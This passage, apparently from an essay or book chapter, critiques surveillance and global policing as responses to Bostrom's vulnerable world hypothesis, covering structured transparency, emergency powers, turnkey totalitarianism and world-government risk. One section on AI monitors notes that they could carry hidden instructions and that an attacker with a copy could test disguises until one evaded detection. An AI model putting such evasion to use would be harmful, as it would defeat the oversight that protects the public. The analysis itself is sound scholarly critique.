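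In July 2014, by contrast, the Board found that another programme, in which the agency collected the communications of particular foreigners abroad, had helped the government to discover previously unknown plots. The two findings suggest that a government can learn more by watching chosen targets closely than by recording a little about everyone. The comparison is imperfect, because the foreign programme also captured what people said. A defender of the Panopticon can add that cameras trained on everyone's hands would reveal much more than a list of phone numbers. But the Board's findings are a good reason to ask for evidence that a surveillance system works before accepting its effects on privacy.

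### Surveillance limited by design

If some surveillance is necessary, engineers might be able to build a system that detects weapons and reveals little else. Bostrom calls one approach "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision, with names and faces removed where possible. For example, engineers could split the key that unlocks a recording among five institutions, so that at least three would have to cooperate to unlock it. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that three or more were corrupt would be about 0.9 per cent. This protection would be lost if one government could appoint the heads of all five.

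Bostrom also imagines ordinary citizens doing some of the checking. The system would send an anonymous clip of suspicious behaviour to 100 people chosen at random, and the authorities would see it unmasked only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of raising a mistaken concern, and they judged independently, fewer than one innocent clip in ten million would reach the authorities. But their mistakes would not be independent, since a clip that misled one viewer would mislead others. Checking eight million clips a day would also require 800 million viewings, and each clip would expose someone's private moments to 100 strangers.

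He sees no fundamental barrier to a system that is effective and somewhat resistant to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. Officials might corrupt the project while building it, or flaws might appear only after the system had run normally for a while. Even a system that worked perfectly might encourage other governments to build versions without the safeguards.

Nielsen's more ambitious goal is "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today. He proposes it as a counterpart to "provably safe AI" because he thinks safe designs help only if AI developers choose to use them, whereas surveillance could also catch those who don't. By "provable" he means mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

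Nielsen is hopeful partly because past surveillance has been so badly designed. Most systems had little outside oversight, rarely divided the work among people with different motives and often had no competition, so designers have hardly tried some obvious improvements. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a phone company cannot imprison its customers, and a system meant to stop attackers would need someone who could. Nielsen leaves the design to later work and suspects there are better responses to a vulnerable world than surveillance. A guarantee of liberties would also cover only those its designers had written down, and a later government might rewrite the list.

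Another idea is to have AI systems do the monitoring and then erase their memories. The monitor would see everything but report only whether it had found preparations for mass destruction, much as a sniffer dog signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside. Rival states might even allow such a monitor into secret laboratories, because it could report whether anyone was building a banned weapon and reveal nothing else.

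People would have to trust that the video had been erased and that nobody had copied it before it reached the monitor. They would also have to trust that the monitor had no hidden instruction to report, say, political meetings. Inspectors could examine its software in advance, but they would have to inspect every update too. An attacker who obtained a copy of the software could test disguises against it until one worked.

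Erasing the memory would also make the monitor less effective. Someone might buy equipment in March, rent a workshop in June and order materials in September. Each step could look innocent, and a monitor that erased its records every night could not connect them. There would be no record to show why it had accused an innocent person or missed an attacker. Keeping records for longer would solve both problems, but it would create the archive of everyone's life that the design was supposed to avoid.

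## Whether the argument serves authoritarian governments

Even a monitor that erased its memory every night would belong to some government, and a later government could switch the erasing off. Many critics therefore object to the trilemma on political grounds. They fear that telling rulers to choose between control and catastrophe gives authoritarian ones an excuse. The objection combines three claims, which need different evidence:

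- Governments will use the argument to justify repression.
- Governments will abuse the powers it recommends, whatever its authors intended.
- The powers could cause a catastrophe of their own.

Repression and abuse would add to the harm a society suffers from surveillance or policing. The claim about catastrophe concerns the trilemma itself, which presents surveillance and policing as ways to avoid a high risk. If either creates a high risk of catastrophe, a society could adopt it and still be in danger.

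### Fear and emergency powers

Governments have often used security threats to claim emergency powers, and Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, warn that the threat of extinction would be especially useful for this, because greater fear can justify more drastic measures. Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), so the criticism came from inside the field. They use "Stomp Reflex" to mean governments' habit of responding to a crisis by reasserting their authority and hiding more of what they do. Writing for the BBC, Kemp also argued that politicians tend to reach for more power in a crisis and were doing so again, according to CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021).

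The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. It allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. Cremer and Kemp also connect the Act with PRISM, a programme that collected data from internet companies, though the legal basis for PRISM was mainly a 2008 law. The bulk collection of phone records is a better example. The government used the Patriot Act to justify it, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act had never authorized it.

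Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent, because they could plausibly devastate civilization. Fear of a sudden war led the United States to give the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead 25 minutes later. The government also kept the weapons under unprecedented secrecy, but Cremer and Kemp doubt that this did much to stop their spread. They conclude that the country became less open and democratic without necessarily becoming safer. However, it kept its elections and courts through four decades of nuclear danger, so a threat on this scale does not always lead to dictatorship.

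Emergency powers may not save lives. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found that natural disasters of a given severity killed more people where the executive had more emergency powers. They had not expected this, and think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. Basic rights also suffered more in countries where it was easier to declare an emergency. Such comparisons can't fully separate the effect of the powers from other differences between countries, and police can't prevent a natural disaster by catching plotters, as they might prevent an attack. But the finding is a reason to ask for evidence before assuming that extra powers make people safer.

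A government could use the trilemma to justify emergency powers for an unusually long time, because wars end but nobody can uninvent a technology. Bostrom's point about timing means that it could demand the powers before the weapon exists, when outsiders have nothing to inspect. Officials could also refuse to explain the danger on the grounds that an explanation might help attackers. Bostrom mentions the worry that a government becomes dangerously unaccountable if it keeps justifying harsh measures with secret information. A similar belief led an American magazine, The Progressive, to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy.

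In Cremer and Kemp's historical examples, governments used terrorism, war and natural disasters to justify repression, without appealing to the vulnerable world hypothesis. The examples make it likely that some government would misuse the argument if it became well known, but we can't infer from them how much repression the argument would add to what governments would have done anyway.

### A hypothesis or a proposal

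Cremer and Kemp call extreme preventive policing and widespread surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution". Cremer introduced their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post titled *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, and some readers objected that this phrase turns Bostrom's conditional claim into a recommendation.

The readers are right about what Bostrom wrote. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and gives no overall verdict on the policies, so he has no preferred solution in the ordinary sense. Cremer and Kemp had anticipated the complaint in a note, which points out that he published in a policy journal, included policy implications, and then took the idea to a popular podcast, a magazine and a TED talk with more than 2.5 million views. The magazine article's advice is still conditional, but it is addressed to readers who can influence policing or global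 governance, and it asks them to consider that fundamental changes there "might be the only way" to stabilize civilization.

Some of Cremer and Kemp's defenders added that a writer who wants to influence policy has to plan for careless readers. They suggested that Bostrom could have chosen a philosophy journal or written much more about the history of totalitarian surveillance. He explains that he says little about the downsides because they are well known. That is reasonable in a paper for specialists, but less so for an audience of millions.

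Ćirković sides with Bostrom, arguing that Bostrom's measures increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat. This is less reassuring because the officials who want the powers, rather than someone independent, would often be the ones estimating how much the country needs them.

Defenders of the trilemma can also reply that an argument's misuse does not make it false. If only mass surveillance could stop a certain weapon, that would remain true when a dictator said it. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the trilemma because they dislike its supporters. But Cremer and Kemp also have a practical worry that their field gives governments drastic ideas without any check on whether the public accepts them. They want proposals to go through assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would bear the risks, though they don't ask researchers to keep quiet. They cite surveys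 that found little public support for using nuclear weapons.

Such assemblies would probably work best before an attack. After the September 11 attacks, the Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1, and Bostrom is plausibly right that people who had just seen great cities destroyed would support jailing the innocent along with the guilty.

### Powers that outlast their purpose

A surveillance system could enable authoritarian rule even if its builders never intend it to, because they can't choose who will control it later. The writer Julian Sanchez, whom Bostrom quotes, imagines a government that installs compulsory cameras in every home, switches them on only with a warrant, and scrupulously respects the law for many years. Sanchez worries that the system would be hard to dismantle and might eventually fall to people who would use it against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced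 confidence in their own judgement. Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism".

Small risks add up across governments as they do across attackers, because an aspiring dictator needs to win only one election to gain control of the surveillance system. Suppose each new government has a 2 per cent chance, an invented figure, of being willing to use the system for authoritarian rule. If a country has 25 governments in a century, the chance that at least one of them is willing is about 40 per cent, though courts or disobedient officials might stop a government that tried.

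Governments in several countries have used powers beyond their original purpose, including powers introduced to fight COVID-19. During the pandemic, people in China needed a green health code on their phones to travel or enter public places. In June 2022, customers of several rural banks that had frozen their deposits tried to gather in Zhengzhou to demand their money. Officials turned the codes of 1,317 of them red, which stopped many from protesting. Singapore's government had promised to use data from its contact-tracing app only for contact tracing, but in January 2021 it disclosed that the police could also use the data in criminal investigations.

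The Patriot Act made it easier for American police to search a home and tell the owner afterwards. In the 2013 fiscal year, the authorities reported more than 11,000 requests connected with such searches. Only 51 concerned terrorism, and most of the rest concerned drugs. These other uses were legal because legislators, though they had terrorism in mind, never limited the searches to it.

Each of these cases also shows some ability to correct mistakes. The Chinese authorities punished five officials over the red codes, and Singapore's parliament restricted police use of the data to investigations of serious crimes. Expiry dates have been less effective. Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

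A defender of the trilemma could accept all this and still prefer the Panopticon to a pandemic that kills a billion people, because blocking a protest or searching a drug dealer's flat does far less harm than the devastation of civilization. The cases are better evidence of who would use the Panopticon than of how much harm they would do with it. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, but cameras that can recognize someone assembling a bomb can also be used to find people painting protest banners.

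### A system built in calm

Bostrom also replies to Sanchez that building surveillance carefully in a quiet period might lower the risk of totalitarianism, because otherwise a government with worse intentions might build it hastily during a crisis.

Whether he is right depends on how likely the crisis is. Suppose a system built in panic has a 40 per cent chance of leading to tyranny and one built in calm has a 10 per cent chance. If there is a 50 per cent chance of a crisis that would make a government build one, waiting carries a 20 per cent risk of tyranny, and building now is safer. If the chance of a crisis is only 10 per cent, waiting carries a 4 per cent risk, and building now is more dangerous. The comparison also depends on the safeguards holding when the crisis comes. If frightened officials would remove them, building early means those officials will have the cameras already in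 place.

The United States has tried building safeguards in a calmer period. After a Senate inquiry exposed abuses by the FBI and other agencies, Congress created a special court in 1978 to approve surveillance for foreign intelligence. But from 2006 the court secretly approved the government's bulk collection of phone records, the kind of surveillance that its founders might have expected it to stop.

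A society could also decide in advance who may authorize emergency surveillance, who can inspect it and when the authority lapses, without building the system itself. Bostrom would object that there might be no time left to build it once the danger was clear. That objection is serious for a weapon that appears without warning, but weaker for dangers such as mirror bacteria, which scientists identified long before anyone could make them.

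Bostrom adds that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return for protection. This is surely possible, but how much extra risk is worth accepting depends on how bad the tyranny would be and how long it would last.

### What surveillance does to dissent

Surveillance can change how people behave even if officials never abuse it. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, a July 2026 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that AI removes the limit that human labour once put on surveillance. The FBI of the 1950s and 1960s tracked suspected communists with wiretaps, informants and paper index cards. AI can examine the contents of communications and answer questions about anyone's movements without an analyst.

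China now has over 600 million surveillance cameras, many of them with facial recognition. The essay describes Lao Duan, who lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, a camera at a major intersection recognized him, and a large electronic billboard displayed his face, name and identity number with a message that he was untrustworthy. The essay also cites a report that the US Department of Homeland Security is rapidly expanding AI surveillance of immigrants, protesters, journalists and legal observers. Governments usually justify such systems by citing security and public safety, and they can want them without fearing the end of civilization.

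The essay draws on Jon Penney's book *Chilling Effects*, which explains how people censor themselves and conform when they think someone is watching. Penney had earlier found some direct evidence of this in visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Visits fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013, although reading the articles was legal and nobody had threatened the readers.

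The essay's larger claim is that perfect enforcement would stop moral progress. Same-sex relationships were once illegal and widely condemned, but in many countries they became accepted and then legal. People could make the case for them partly because some had been able to live as they wished while the law still forbade it. Perfect enforcement would have prevented that. Bostrom similarly warns that people with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives would no longer find refuge in anonymity.

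But intense surveillance has not ended dissent. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID-19 restrictions despite the cameras, and the government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks. The police traced and questioned many of the protesters afterwards, so fewer people may protest next time. The claim that social progress would become impossible is a prediction about far more complete surveillance than anyone has studied.

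### The Ye Wenjie effect

Repression might also produce more of the people whom surveillance is supposed to catch. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, an astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade, but the military later recruits her for a secret radio base because of her talent. She comes to despise humanity, and when a message from another planet warns humans not to answer, she replies and invites its inhabitants to invade.

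Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, either by drawing people into its own worship of death or by making its victims hate the world. This could create a vicious circle in which more surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which creates more would-be destroyers, which seems to justify more surveillance. Ćirković would break the circle by working against totalitarian movements and deradicalizing people, and suspects that those who turned against the world because they hated tyranny may be the easiest to win back.

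The proposal rests on a novel and on general scholarship about totalitarianism, with no data on actual attackers. The novel itself contains a counterexample, because Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire who turned against humanity through radical environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo, a real group, also developed in a democracy, Japan. Repression may lead some people into the residual, but it may not be the main route.

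How much the Ye Wenjie effect matters depends on how good the surveillance is. A system that stops 30 per cent of attempts does more harm than good if it increases the number of attackers by more than 43 per cent. A system that stops 99.99 per cent would have to multiply their number by 10,000 to cancel its benefit, which would turn 8,000 attackers into 80 million. So the effect is a weak objection to a perfected Panopticon, but a much stronger one to the patchy systems that governments would run for years before then.

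Ye is also an insider when she sends her reply. The regime that ruined her life gave her access to the transmitter because it needed her skill. A surveillance state would need thousands of capable people to run its laboratories and monitoring centres, and some of them would have reasons to hate it.

### Policing and the fear of being disarmed

The policing option raises the same questions between states. Bostrom accepts that one dominant superpower could in theory be enough to stabilize the world, and adds that the means need not all be fully legitimate. Cremer and Kemp point to a passage in his earlier work about technologies that threaten extinction. He wrote there that if treaties failed to control such a technology, other nations should treat a decision to develop it as an act of aggression that would justify a pre-emptive attack.

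The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how global policing can go wrong. The United States and its allies justified the invasion largely by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. The war and its aftermath killed well over 100,000 people. A power that polices the world on secret evidence will sometimes act on a mistake or a pretext, and other countries may be unable to tell which.

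Planning to dominate rivals can also make them more dangerous. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later Western air power helped rebels to overthrow its leader. North Korea's government cited Libya as a reason to keep its own weapons. Similarly, if an AI developer reveals that it will use its lead to disable everyone else's projects, its rivals have a reason to hurry, neglect safety and perhaps strike first. If the developer hides the plan, nobody outside can check whether its leaders are fit to carry it out.

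Defenders of policing can point to nuclear control, which has kept the number of nuclear states at nine. But that system used incentives as well as threats. States that gave up the bomb got help with civilian nuclear power, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament, a promise they have only partly kept. Policing is more likely to last if the countries under it get something in return, and a superpower that could impose its will would have less reason to offer anything.

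### Catastrophes caused by governments

So far the harm has mostly been far below the threshold of devastation. Some critics go further and argue that a world government able to run the Panopticon would itself be a catastrophic risk. States have caused many of the deadliest events in history, often within their own borders. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed roughly 30 million people between 1959 and 1961, far more than any small group has killed.

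Even this famine killed only about 1 per cent of the world's population, far below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent. But borders limited the damage. In Cambodia the Khmer Rouge killed between 1.5 and 2 million of about 8 million people in less than four years, until Vietnam invaded and removed them from power. A world government would have no neighbour that could invade to stop it, and if it killed the same share of today's population, 1.5 to 2 billion people would die.

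Critics give several reasons why a world government might become murderous or reckless. It would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would treat opposition as a threat to humanity's survival. It might blame hardship on an unpopular group, as many governments have. It would want better weapons than anyone else had, and might look for black balls while banning the research that could protect people from them. Bostrom suggests that a global institution could keep a nuclear arsenal in case a state tried to rearm, but a regime could also use those weapons in a civil war.

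Cremer and Kemp observe that the main creators of catastrophic hazards, such as powerful states and large technology firms, often control the surveillance too. The Soviet government, for example, ran a secret biological weapons programme, and cameras around citizens' necks would not have revealed it to anyone who wanted to stop it.

These critics also argue that a government able to solve a problem won't necessarily do so. Many governments spend billions subsidizing fossil fuels, though they could save money by stopping. The warning is fair, but the comparison is flawed because the harm from a subsidy is spread thinly over the public, while a pandemic that devastated civilization would threaten the rulers and their families too. Even a selfish world government would want to prevent that. It would have much less reason to prevent famine in a distant province or to tell the truth about an accident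 in its own laboratories.

The claim that a world government would commit mass murder is speculative, because no world government has ever existed. The Khmer Rouge and the Great Leap Forward were extreme even for dictatorships, and most governments don't commit mass murder. But even a small chance of it matters when the alternative carries a risk of only a few per cent.

### Whether a monopoly could be tolerable

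Choussat's defence of a monopoly on superintelligence depends on the hope that, once goods are extremely cheap, a little altruism among the rulers would be enough to keep everyone comfortable.

One objection is that ruthless rulers would push the kinder ones aside. Choussat's answer is deterrence. The United States does not overthrow North Korea's government, though it is vastly stronger, because North Korea could do unacceptable damage in return. Similarly, a few altruists inside the ruling group could threaten to use their own terrible weapons if the others tried to get rid of the population. Superintelligent systems could help all sides make binding agreements.

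North Korea's leaders threaten retaliation to save themselves, while the altruists would have to risk destroying everything to save strangers, and their colleagues might doubt that they would do it. The arrangement also brings back the balance of terror that monopoly was supposed to replace, though among fewer people.

The argument that supporting everyone else would be cheap has some force. If ten people rule, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of caring enough to pay for everyone else, the chance that at least one does is 89 per cent. But these chances would not be independent, because similar ambitions would have brought the rulers to power. Any altruism would also have to last. If the last altruist has a 10 per cent chance of losing influence in each generation, the chance that this happens within ten generations is 65 per cent.

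People would also lose more than comfort. Cremer and Kemp note that democracies prevent famines, and one common explanation is that hungry voters can remove a government. Under Choussat's monopoly, people would depend on the rulers' goodwill for food. Choussat would prefer to lock in everyone's welfare and political rights when superintelligence arrives. That would be much better, but the rulers would have to agree to it when they had the least need to.

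### Tyranny as an unbounded harm

The earlier tests for unbounded harm were whether damage spreads by itself, whether it has a ceiling and whether society can recover. A tyranny in one country usually counts as a bounded harm. It can be monstrous, but it affects a limited population, and most such tyrannies end through defeat, revolt or the death of the ruler. A tyranny over the whole world would not need to spread, because it would already be everywhere, and its ceiling would be the world's whole population.

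The main uncertainty is whether people could recover from a world dictatorship, because a world government would be what Bostrom calls a "single point of failure". A national dictatorship with a 2 per cent chance of ending each year would have a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. If total surveillance and the absence of foreign enemies cut that yearly chance to 0.1 per cent for a world dictatorship, it would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century. Such a regime need not be permanent, since its rulers would still die and quarrel over the succession, but it could outlast everyone alive when it began.

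A lasting world tyranny therefore counts as an unbounded harm, at least if it kills on a large scale or suppresses all change. Anyone who thinks a small chance of civilizational devastation justifies extreme measures has to take a small chance of such a tyranny just as seriously.

The two risks can be compared using the earlier example, in which narrow controls cut the chance of devastation this century from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Suppose universal surveillance would remove whatever risk remained, and that a lasting tyranny would be as bad as devastation. Surveillance would then be worth its danger if its chance of leading to such a tyranny were below 10 per cent in a world without narrow controls, or below 2 per cent in a world that already had them. If, as in the earlier example, there is a 40 per cent chance that some government in the next century would try to use the system to impose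 a tyranny, and one such attempt in ten led to a lasting one, the risk would be 4 per cent. Because that is above 2 per cent but below 10 per cent, surveillance would make sense only where narrow controls had failed.
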